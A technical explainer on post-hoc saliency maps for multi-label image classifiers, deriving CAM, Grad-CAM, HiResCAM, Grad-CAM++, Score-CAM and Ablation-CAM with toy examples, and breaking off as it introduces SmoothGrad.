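# Post-hoc importance maps for multi-label image classifiers

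## Multi-label classifiers and importance maps

A multi-label image classifier is a neural network that gives each category, or label, on a fixed list a separate score for being present in an image. One image can have several labels. For example, a street photograph may show a car, a bicycle and a person. An importance map, also called a saliency map, attribution map or heatmap, is an array that gives each region of the image a value for its importance to one of those scores. Researchers usually display the map as a colour overlay on the image, and use it mainly to check what a classifier relied on. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025), for example, uses such maps to find classifiers that rely on backgrounds or watermarks, a fault that can leave test performance almost unchanged.

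### From image to logit

Most multi-label classifiers start from a network already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In their survey *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) name two families of these networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks such as ResNet, as the field's foundation.

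A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. It slides each filter across its input and records, at every position, how strongly the filter responds there. Each filter is a feature detector, or channel, and the grid of its responses is a feature map. Later layers combine the channels of earlier ones, so that they respond to more complex patterns on a coarser grid. After the last convolutional layer a typical network averages each feature map down to one number, f_d for channel d, and a final linear layer forms a weighted sum for each label c:

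z_c = b_c + Σ_d w_(c,d) · f_d

The result z_c is the label's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. All labels use the same channels and differ only in their weights w and offset b.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it, turns each patch into a vector (a token) and adds information about the patch's position. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, fed chest X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to a transformer with 16-pixel patches, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 tokens. Layers of self-attention then update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. In the standard design, an additional class token, which corresponds to no patch, gathers information from the whole image, and the final linear layer computes the logits from it. This mixing matters for explanation because, as Wall, Wang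 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, deep tokens often no longer correspond to one place in the image. They add that arranging the tokens back into a grid is a display step and does not imply that the network represents space that way.

### Scores, losses and thresholds

A logit is hard to read on its own, so the network converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1. Multi-label classifiers normally use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which scores each label separately. Single-label classifiers use the softmax, which divides e^(z_c) by its sum over all classes, so the scores add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. For logits of 2, 2 and −2, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, so the first two labels can both count as present. The softmax gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

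The same effect occurs in real photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes an image containing both ice cream and chocolate sauce, where a softmax classifier gave ice cream 0.47 and chocolate sauce 0.44. The ratio of the scores implies that the logits differed by only about 0.07, but neither score reached 0.5 because the two classes had to share the probability. With either function, a confidence score of 0.9 means that the label is correct nine times in ten only if the classifier is well calibrated.

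The output function comes with a matching training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a softmax classifier it is cross-entropy (CE), −ln p_t, where p_t is the score of the one correct class. For sigmoid outputs it is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which adds up one yes-or-no penalty per label:

BCE = −Σ_c [ y_c · ln p_c + (1 − y_c) · ln(1 − p_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent. A score of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 when the label is present and 2.13 when it is absent, regardless of the other labels. BCE therefore doesn't make labels compete directly, though training still links them through the channels they share.

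A multi-label classifier needs a decision threshold to turn scores into a list of reported labels. Faruqui and Dubey used 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a classifier that reports every label scoring above 0.3, or a logit of about −0.85. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list, so the user sees more maps, but it doesn't change the map for any given label.

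### The standard datasets

Single-label classification assumes one dominant object per image. The usual competition version of ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 classes and one correct label for each image. Multi-label work mainly uses PASCAL VOC and Microsoft COCO, two sets of everyday photographs. In medicine, it mainly uses chest X-rays, where one patient may have several findings. The photograph counts below come from Zhu and colleagues. The X-ray row shows how Faruqui and Dubey split VinDr-CXR, a set in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality.

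| Dataset | Labels | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 5,011 | – | 4,952 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 20 | 11,540 | – | 10,991 |
| COCO 2014 | 80 | 82,081 | 40,137 | – |
| VinDr-CXR | 14 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

For COCO, researchers use the validation images as the test set.

Unlike the photographs, most of the X-rays have nothing to label. Of the 1,500 test X-rays, 1,060 show none of the 14 abnormalities, and the other 440 provide 1,561 pairs of an image and a boxed finding, about three and a half per image. A network that predicted no abnormalities for any image would get every label right on 71% of them, and one of Faruqui and Dubey's transformers, before any special training, scored 71.5% on that measure. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide here, which is one reason to examine what produces each positive score.

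Allowing several labels also changes what the network has to learn. Zhu and colleagues describe a conflict that arises when the network summarises the whole image in one vector. Training on pictures of a cat alone or a dog alone pushes the weights for the two labels apart, but a picture of both pulls them together because its single vector must score highly on each label. In their plots of COCO images, the label weights lay away from the centres of the single-label clusters, as this account predicts.

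### The common procedure

Methods for computing a map differ a good deal in their mathematics, but the steps around the computation are nearly always the same. Faruqui and Dubey's X-ray classifiers illustrate these steps.

1. Choose a label. A user without annotations starts from the labels that the classifier reported. Faruqui and Dubey, who had annotations, took every finding that radiologists had boxed, whether or not the network reported it.
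2. Fix the target score, the single number that the map is to explain. According to Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, this is usually the label's logit or its probability, but it can also be a comparison with a similar class. Faruqui and Dubey used the raw logit.
3. Compute the importance of each region to that score. Some methods combine the feature maps of a late layer, as Grad-CAM does, the method Faruqui and Dubey chose. Others trace the score back to individual pixels, or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes.
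4. Enlarge and normalise the map. A late layer has a coarse grid, so software interpolates the values up to the size of the image. It then commonly subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, which stretches the map from 0 to 1. Faruqui and Dubey did this for each label separately. Every map then has a brightest point of about 1 (unless it is blank), however weak the original evidence.
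5. Overlay the map on the image and show the label's confidence score beside it.
6. Repeat for each reported label, keeping the image, the network and the method fixed.

A multi-label explanation differs most visibly from a single heatmap in the last step. The researchers' method searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the model to recognise a class. They ran it on the ice cream photograph once for each food, changing only the target class, and got two masks over clearly different parts of the scene. This is the behaviour users hope for, but a single image only illustrates it, and the classifier used softmax.

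Two people can follow all six steps and still get different maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what counts as a missing feature or which reference image to compare against. They recommend reporting these choices with the heatmap. For a multi-label classifier, the report should also state the target score, since readers can't tell from "the map for pneumonia" whether it explains a logit or a probability.

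### What post-hoc excludes

An explanation is post-hoc if it is applied to a trained classifier without changing the classifier, so computing an importance map does not affect the classifier's scores.

That rules out networks in which the map is part of the prediction. The clearest multi-label example is Attri-Net, a chest X-ray model that Sun, Woerner and colleagues proposed in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023). It generates a map for each finding, then passes that map to a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes how the map shown to the user comes from the same products of weight and map value that the regression adds up. Sun and colleagues compared the model with five post-hoc techniques on three X-ray datasets and concluded that current post-hoc techniques do not perform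 adequately when findings occur together. They were testing their own alternative, so the result needs independent support, but the criticism is specific to the multi-label case and deserves an answer.

Training a classifier on its own maps also falls outside the definition, even when the method that makes the maps is an ordinary post-hoc one. Faruqui and Dubey, for example, added a penalty to the training loss whenever the strongest part of a label's Grad-CAM map fell outside that label's boxes. For one convolutional network, the share of map values inside the correct boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, went from 0.690 to 0.692. These results come from single training runs, but they show that a map can change greatly with almost no change in the classifier's performance.

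### Three questions about a map

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and that users often want comparisons ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?") that most methods do not address. Even for a single label with no comparison, people use the same map to answer at least three different questions. These questions arise, for example, when a classifier reports "boat" and the map highlights the water around the hull.

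Localisation is the degree to which an importance map falls on the labelled object. Researchers measure it against boxes or outlines that people have drawn. But a rectangle around a lesion also includes healthy tissue, and Faruqui and Dubey found that a map visibly close to the right structure can score near zero when the box is very small.

A map that highlights water for the label "boat" may be entirely right about which regions moved the score, because the classifier may have learned that water predicts boats. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model computed, whether or not a person finds it sensible. Agreement with bounding boxes cannot establish faithfulness. Testing it requires an intervention, such as hiding the water and checking whether the score for "boat" falls. Eshghi and colleagues separate faithfulness from agreement with the boxes because a sharp map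 can be unfaithful, and a faithful map can expose an unwanted shortcut. Faruqui and Dubey likewise present their gains as better alignment with the boxes, not as proof of causal faithfulness.

An importance map that highlights water does not show which learned features the network used. The network could have responded to the colour, the ripples or the line of the horizon, which all occupy the same pixels. *CE-FAM* (2025) notes that saliency maps highlight regions and leave users to interpret them. Hinns and Martens partly address this by totalling map values over named segments, such as "eyes", across many images. However, a segment's name is a human description of a place, and the channel that responded there may detect something else.

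### From 2013 to the present

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began this line of work for deep networks with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their class saliency map ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would alter the class score, and it takes a single backward pass through the network. They credited a similar technique from 2010 for an earlier kind of classifier. They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, and explanation and localisation have been closely linked since. Their method, which was not trained on object locations, had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was.

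Class activation mapping followed in 2016. It computed a map from the last feature maps, but only in networks with a particular final layer. Grad-CAM soon removed most of that restriction by using gradients. Eshghi and colleagues trace later developments through 57 papers on methods: channel weights computed without gradients, finer resolution, versions for transformers, and recently maps that use large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. Many of the later methods are used as much to find or outline objects as to explain a classifier.

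Grad-CAM is currently the most common explanation method, at least in medicine, where reviewers have counted. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports 76 uses of explanation methods, 36 of them Grad-CAM, and finds that three-quarters of the studies used post-hoc methods alone. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Grad-CAM and its relatives appear in 21 of 32 studies. Because both reviews set out to study explanation, they give little evidence of how common it is among classifiers in general. In broader reviews, a minority of studies used explanation methods, with 47 of 127 in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* and 40 of 213 in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

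These counts cover medical classifiers in general. Recent work on multi-label classifiers includes Faruqui and Dubey's X-ray models (one convolutional network and three transformers) and *SketchXplain* (2026), which computes one Grad-CAM map for each of several concepts that may occur together in an image. Grad-CAM was designed around convolutional channels, but researchers now routinely apply it to transformers. Wall and colleagues identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and most of these papers do not fully explain how they adapted it.

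## Maps built from the last convolutional layer

In many convolutional networks, a label's logit is a weighted sum of the channel averages of the last feature maps, and each average is a sum over positions in the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which builds an importance map by splitting the logit into contributions from each position. Most of CAM's successors keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only how they compute the weights.

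### Class activation mapping

Let A_d(i,j) be the response of channel d at position (i,j) on a grid of N positions. Global average pooling, the step that reduces each feature map to one number, gives

f_d = (1/N) Σ_(i,j) A_d(i,j)

Substituting this into the logit, z_c = b_c + Σ_d w_(c,d) · f_d, and changing the order of the sums gives

z_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_(i,j) M_c(i,j), where M_c(i,j) = Σ_d w_(c,d) · A_d(i,j)

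M_c is the class activation map for label c. Its value at each position is the sum of the channel responses there, each multiplied by the label's weight for that channel. The logit is exactly the average of the map plus the bias b_c.

Zhou and colleagues used sums instead of averages, which only rescales the map. They also fixed the biases at 0 because they had little or no effect on classification. They derived the method for a softmax classifier, where adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A sigmoid classifier compares each label's score with a fixed threshold, so each bias matters separately.

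The maps for two labels can differ only through the weights, but the difference can be large. Zhou and colleagues compare maps for the five highest-scoring classes for a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" covers the round upper part, while the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Several popular networks of the time, including AlexNet and VGG, ended in a stack of fully connected layers, which mix all positions together. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers and retrained the networks. VGG's error rate on the ImageNet validation set rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. For these networks CAM was not really post-hoc, since it explained a modified and less accurate classifier. ResNets and DenseNets already have the required final layers, so CAM works on them without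 modification.

The pooling step also affects how much of an object a map covers. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GoogLeNet that kept each channel's maximum instead of its average. The two versions classified about equally well, but localisation error was 45.3% with the maximum and 43.0% with the average. An image counted as correct if any of five guesses had the right class and box. They attribute the higher error to the maximum depending on only one position, whereas an average rises with every part of the object that the channel detects.

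### A toy network with three labels

A very small network with two channels, a 2×2 grid and three labels (horse, person and dog) is enough to show the arithmetic. The photograph shows a horse at top left and a person at bottom right. Channel 1 has a response of 4 at top left, and channel 2 has a response of 4 at bottom right. All other responses are 0, so each channel averages 1.

| Label | Weights (channels 1, 2) | Bias | Logit | Sigmoid score | Map at top left (horse) | Map at bottom right (person) |
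|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (3, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0.95 | 12 | 4 |
| Person | (−1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | −4 | 12 |
| Dog | (0.5, 0) | −2.5 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0 |

The other two corners are 0 in every map. For the horse label, the top-left value is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12 and the bottom-right value is 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. The four values average 4, and adding the bias of −1 gives the logit of 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier assigns the labels horse and person but not dog.

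The horse map has a value of 4 on the person. This leakage is not an error in the map, because channel 2 does raise the horse logit. A network could learn such a weight from training photographs in which most horses have riders. In *MinMax-CAM*, David, Pedrini and Dias try to reduce this kind of overlap by subtracting the weights of the other labels present.

The person map is negative on the horse because channel 1 lowers the person logit. The dog map has no negative values, but the dog logit is −2 because the map's values average only 0.5 and the bias is −2.5. A bias has no position in the image, so none of these maps can show it. A user who saw only the dog map would see mild support for a dog where the horse is standing, but couldn't tell from it why the classifier did not report a dog.

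### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a particular final layer by taking the channel weights from gradients. The gradient ∂z_c/∂A_d(i,j) is the rate at which the logit changes as the response of channel d at position (i,j) changes. Grad-CAM averages it over the grid and uses the result as the channel's weight:

α_(c,d) = (1/N) Σ_(i,j) ∂z_c/∂A_d(i,j)

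L_c(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_d α_(c,d) · A_d(i,j) )

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with 0. The layers after the feature maps, known as the head, can have any form as long as software can compute gradients through them.

In the toy network, raising channel 1 by 1 at any one position raises the channel's average by 1/4 and the horse logit by 3/4. The average gradient is therefore 3/4 for channel 1, and it is 1/4 for channel 2. The Grad-CAM map for horse is 3 at top left and 1 at bottom right, which is the CAM map divided by 4. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that the two maps are proportional in this way for every network with average pooling and one linear layer. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor, so on an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional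 layer gives the same picture as CAM followed by ReLU.

In one of the original tests of Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues took PASCAL VOC photographs containing exactly two annotated categories, made a map for each category, and asked 43 online workers which category each map depicted. The workers chose correctly for 61% of the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level map, and for 44% of the pixel-level maps alone. Adding Grad-CAM made the maps more class-specific, but guessing would score 50%, so the workers often could not tell which label a map explained.

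### Where HiResCAM differs

Averaging the gradient loses information if the head treats positions differently. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each response by its own gradient:

H_c(i,j) = Σ_d ∂z_c/∂A_d(i,j) · A_d(i,j)

Suppose a channel has activations (2, 2) at two positions, with gradients (+1, −1). The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0 and produces the map (0, 0). HiResCAM produces (2, −2), which shows that the first position raises the logit and the second lowers it by the same amount.

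Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so it can leave out a channel that affects the logit. If a channel has activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1) at two positions, it adds 2 to the logit, but its average gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM leaves the channel out. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, which gives (3, −1). Grad-CAM can also highlight a position that has no effect. If the activations are (2, 2) and the gradients are (2, 0), Grad-CAM produces (2, 2), although the second position contributes nothing to the logit. HiResCAM produces (4, 0).

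Gradients like these occur when the head is a single linear layer with a separate weight for every channel at every position:

z_c = b_c + Σ_d Σ_(i,j) w_(c,d,i,j) · A_d(i,j)

The gradient of the logit with respect to each response is that response's weight, so each product in HiResCAM is one of the terms the network added to compute the logit. Summing the map over all positions gives z_c − b_c. A head with average pooling is the special case in which a channel's weight is w_(c,d)/N at every position. In the toy network, the HiResCAM values are 3 and 1 for horse, −1 and 3 for person, and 0.5 and 0 for dog. They sum to 4, 2 and 0.5, and adding the biases gives the logits 3, 2 and −2.

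Because the values add up, a user can divide the evidence between parts of the image. In the toy network, a quarter of the positive evidence for "horse" comes from the person's position. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, do the same with real photographs, using an outline of the object to separate it from its background. They tested a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where each bird appeared only in its usual habitat. The background accounted for 46% of the prediction score on average. When they swapped the habitats, accuracy fell from 98% to 41%.

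Setpal and Liu also remark that Grad-CAM lacks this link between map values and logits. This is generally true, but a ResNet-50 with its usual pooling is an exception because its Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are identical before ReLU. Setpal and Liu's method, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts one class's HiResCAM map from another's.

HiResCAM also loses its guarantee when the head is more complex. Suppose a single response a reaches the logit through a hidden unit that computes ReLU(a − 3). If a is 4, the logit is 1 and the gradient is 1, so HiResCAM assigns the position a value of 4, which leaves out the hidden unit's offset of −3. Draelos and Carin state that for heads with several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations. Where trustworthy explanations matter, they recommend CAM with a pooled network or HiResCAM with a network that ends in one linear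 layer.

Their experiments used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with the pooling removed, so that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM could produce different maps. On PASCAL VOC 2012, they measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM scored 0 for all 20 labels, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's score follows from the definition, since the locations used were defined by the same products that HiResCAM displays. The experiment does show that Grad-CAM's maps departed from the network's calculation for every label.

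The order was reversed for localisation. Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM maps, with an intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most labels. For "person", they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 65% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 22%. Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM spreads importance beyond the regions the network used, and that this often happens to cover more of the object.

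Such spreading can mislead when the exact region matters. In Draelos and Carin's chest CT examples, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung findings, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the heart and the body wall. A clinician could have concluded from the Grad-CAM map that the classifier was relying on the wrong organ.

### What ReLU discards

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the features that support the label. They expect negative regions to belong to other categories, and found that maps without ReLU sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. David and colleagues add the practical reason that, without ReLU, the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1 makes the most negative region blank and gives some brightness to regions that had no effect. For example, the toy person map of −4, 0, 0 and 12 would become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the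 two empty corners would no longer be blank.

After ReLU, the person map is 0 everywhere except for the 12 on the person. It omits the horse's negative contribution to "person", even though it looks like an ideal explanation. It also no longer matches the logit, since its average is 3 and the logit is 2. A region that belongs to another class may be a distraction in a single-label task, but here the classifier has also reported that other class, so a user may well want to know how the region affects "person".

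Selvaraju and colleagues show the discarded part by reversing the sign of the gradients before applying ReLU. The resulting map, which they call a counterfactual explanation, highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the label. In the toy network, the reversed map for "person" highlights only the horse.

Even the two maps together lose some information. Both methods add the channels at each position before applying ReLU, so contributions of +5 and −5 from two channels at the same position cancel to 0. The position then looks the same as one where neither channel responded.

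### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix a problem that arises when one image contains several objects of the same class. In its example, three channels on a grid of 80 positions each respond to a different instance or part of the object, at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The gradient is 1 where a channel responds and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradient over the grid gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region almost disappears from the map. Dividing the sum by the number of active positions instead would give every channel a weight of 1.

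Grad-CAM++ generalises this idea. It discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one its own coefficient:

weight of channel d = Σ_(i,j) a_d(i,j) · ReLU(g_d(i,j)), where a_d(i,j) = 1 / (2 + g_d(i,j) · S_d)

Here g_d(i,j) is the gradient of the logit and S_d is the sum of the channel's responses over the grid. This short form of the coefficient comes from Lerma and Lucas (2022), *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*. The coefficient is 0 where the gradient is 0.

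On the toy network, the horse label gets coefficients of 1/5 for channel 1 and 1/3 for channel 2. The resulting map has a value of 2.4 on the horse and 1.33 on the person. The value leaked onto the person rises from 33% of the peak under Grad-CAM to 56%, because channel 1 has more evidence but gets the lower coefficient.

In real networks the coefficients rarely vary this much. Lerma and Lucas computed them for a VGG-16 network on 10,000 images and found that they stayed close to 1/2. In one image, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. In a pooled network, the terms g_d · S_d add up over the channels to the logit minus the bias. With 512 channels instead of two, each term is usually tiny compared with the 2 in the denominator, which keeps the coefficients near 1/2. Equal coefficients make no difference after rescaling, so the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

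Lerma and Lucas also dispute the derivation of Grad-CAM++. It starts from one equation per class with many unknown coefficients, which has infinitely many solutions, and then treats the coefficients as constants when they are not. The formula is also unstable because its denominator can come close to 0. The most extreme coefficients in their test were about −1.4 million and 559,000. On 4,219 images that the network classified confidently and correctly, they found that Grad-CAM++ was in most cases not significantly better than Grad-CAM with positive gradients only.

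Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported gains over the original Grad-CAM. When they dimmed each PASCAL VOC 2007 image according to its map, confidence fell by an average of 19.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 28.5% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did better on the share of images in which confidence rose, with 21.4% against 19.0% for Grad-CAM++. If Lerma and Lucas are right, the gains come mainly from dropping the negative gradients.

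In a multi-label classifier, dropping negative gradients removes evidence against a label before the channels are added, so the +5 and −5 in the earlier example become 5 instead of 0. The map can then brighten where another label's object had cancelled the evidence. The original problem is also less relevant here than it seems. Finding three dogs for the label "dog" is a different task from separating a dog from a horse. And in a pooled network the gradient is the same at every position, so a small region does not reduce a channel's weight.

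Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations called Grad-CAM use only positive gradients, and that others take gradients of the softmax output instead of the logit. Comparing published maps therefore requires checking the code as well as the method's name.

### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing a feature. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM therefore measure the score directly, using only forward passes.

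*Score-CAM* (Wang et al., 2019) uses each channel's feature map as a mask. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it and feeds the result to the classifier. The target label's score for the masked image determines the channel's weight, and the final map is again a weighted sum of feature maps. In the toy photograph, the mask from channel 2 would leave only the person visible, so channel 2's weight in the horse map would depend on the classifier's horse score for that picture of the person.

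Scoring the masked photograph does not measure exactly how channel 2 affected the horse score in the original, because other channels can also respond to the region the mask selects. If the score is a probability, it cannot be negative, so a channel that counts against a label still receives a small positive weight.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, switch off channels inside the network instead of changing the image. A channel's weight is the proportional drop in the label's score when all its responses are set to 0. In the toy network, setting channel 1 to 0 lowers the horse logit from 3 to 0, a drop of 100%, and setting channel 2 to 0 lowers it from 3 to 2, a drop of one third. The horse map is therefore 4 at top left and 1.33 at bottom right, the same ratio as in the CAM map.

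The match is exact only because both channels average 1. With a pooled linear head, removing channel d changes the logit by w_(c,d) · f_d. Ablation-CAM then multiplies this change by the feature map, so a channel's activity counts twice, which gives strongly active channels more influence.

Ablation is more useful when the head is not linear. In the example with the hidden unit ReLU(a − 3) and a response of 4, the gradient multiplied by the response gave 4. Ablation sets the response to 0, which lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so it gives 1, the true effect of removing the response.

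With sigmoid classifiers, a proportional drop can give a channel's weight the wrong sign because logits can be negative. If removing channel 1 lowers the dog logit from −2 to −2.5, the drop is 0.5, but dividing it by −2 gives a weight of −0.25. The channel is then counted as evidence against a dog instead of for one, and ReLU leaves the map blank. This can affect labels that users see, since a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 reports some labels with negative logits. Using the plain drop, or dividing by the logit's absolute value, avoids the problem.

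### Why the maps are coarse

All these maps have the resolution of the layer they come from. Selvaraju and colleagues got a 14 by 14 grid from the last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. GoogLeNet's last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's final layers to obtain a 14 by 14 grid, added a new convolutional layer and retrained. The five-guess localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, although the other changes may have contributed.

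Enlarging the map does not restore the missing detail. If a small dog and a horse's leg occupy the same cell, a label's map has one value for both. Interpolation blends neighbouring cells, which gives the overlay a smooth outline that the network did not compute. David and colleagues note that the boundaries are less precise than those of pixel-level gradient maps.

The value in a cell can also depend on pixels outside it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single response may depend on a large part of the image. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to positions on the feature grid. It guarantees that the response at top left added 3 to the horse logit, but pixels outside that cell may have helped produce the response.

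Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can both use an earlier layer to get a finer grid. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM is much worse at distinguishing classes in shallower layers. HiResCAM's exact sum also no longer holds in general, because the layers between an earlier feature map and the logit are not linear.

### What each extra label costs

The methods differ in how much computation they can share between the maps for different labels. All of them can share the forward pass that produces the feature maps, because it also produces every label's logit.

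| Method | Weight on a channel | Extra work for the first map | Extra work for each further label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Final-layer weight | One weighted sum | One weighted sum |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | One partial backward pass | One partial backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted positive gradients | One partial backward pass | One partial backward pass |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | One partial backward pass, or none with a linear head | The same again |
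| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | One full forward pass per channel | One weighted sum |
| Ablation-CAM | Proportional drop in score | One run of the head per channel | One weighted sum |

The backward pass is partial because it stops at the last convolutional layer. With a linear head, even this partial pass is unnecessary because the gradients are weights the software already has. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) also uses the linear final layer to produce maps without backward passes, after a one-time calibration. CAM already does this on pooled networks, so *NObSP* is more distinctive in that it aims to avoid counting evidence twice when learned features overlap.

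For a single map from a network with 512 channels, Score-CAM needs 512 additional forward passes, while Grad-CAM needs one partial backward pass. But the masks do not depend on the label, and each masked image yields a score for every label, so the same 512 passes are enough for all 80 labels in COCO if the software stores all the outputs. Ablation-CAM also shares its runs across labels, and each run takes less computation because it starts from the stored feature maps. Code written to explain one class at a time may repeat all of this computation for every label.

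## Maps traced back to the pixels

Other methods continue past the coarse grid of the last feature maps, back through every layer to the image, and give each pixel its own value. That value can measure either how much the label's logit would respond to a change in the pixel or how much of the logit the pixel accounts for, and these two quantities can differ greatly.

### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a bias. The size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel can change the logit. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given image x. The weights of that function are the gradients ∂z_c/∂x_i of the label's logit with respect to the pixel values x_i. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds them all in one backward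 pass.

A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient among red, green and blue. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative. In a multi-label image, taking absolute values also hides whether the pixels of another object raise or lower the label's score.

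### Sensitivity and contribution

If the toy network's feature maps stand in for the pixels, they show how sensitivity differs from contribution. The horse logit's gradient for channel 1 is 3/4 at every position, so a map of the gradient would not locate the horse. Multiplying the gradient by the response, as HiResCAM does, gives each position's contribution, which is 3 on the horse and 0 in the empty corners. In a real network the gradient varies across the image, because the pixels determine which ReLU units are active, but it still describes the effect of changing a pixel rather than the pixel's contribution.

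A pixel can also contribute a great deal to a label's score when its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the whole score. This is called saturation, and it could occur in an image classifier when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for a label.

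Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel value by its gradient:

x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

For a linear classifier, the products are the exact contributions and add up to the logit minus the bias. In a saturated network, the product fails along with the gradient, because a zero gradient makes the product zero (2 × 0 = 0 in the example above).

Multiplying by the image also introduces faults. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Many classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images, which makes 0 a mid-grey, so grey objects are the ones that may be missed. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map when the gradient has none, so a map may look sharp because of the photograph.

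### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps usually look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the dots may accurately show how the network decides, but they favour the explanation that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They moved one image a very short distance in a random direction. Every image along the way looked the same to a person, and the network classified it correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

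SmoothGrad averages over these fluctuations. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M_c for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

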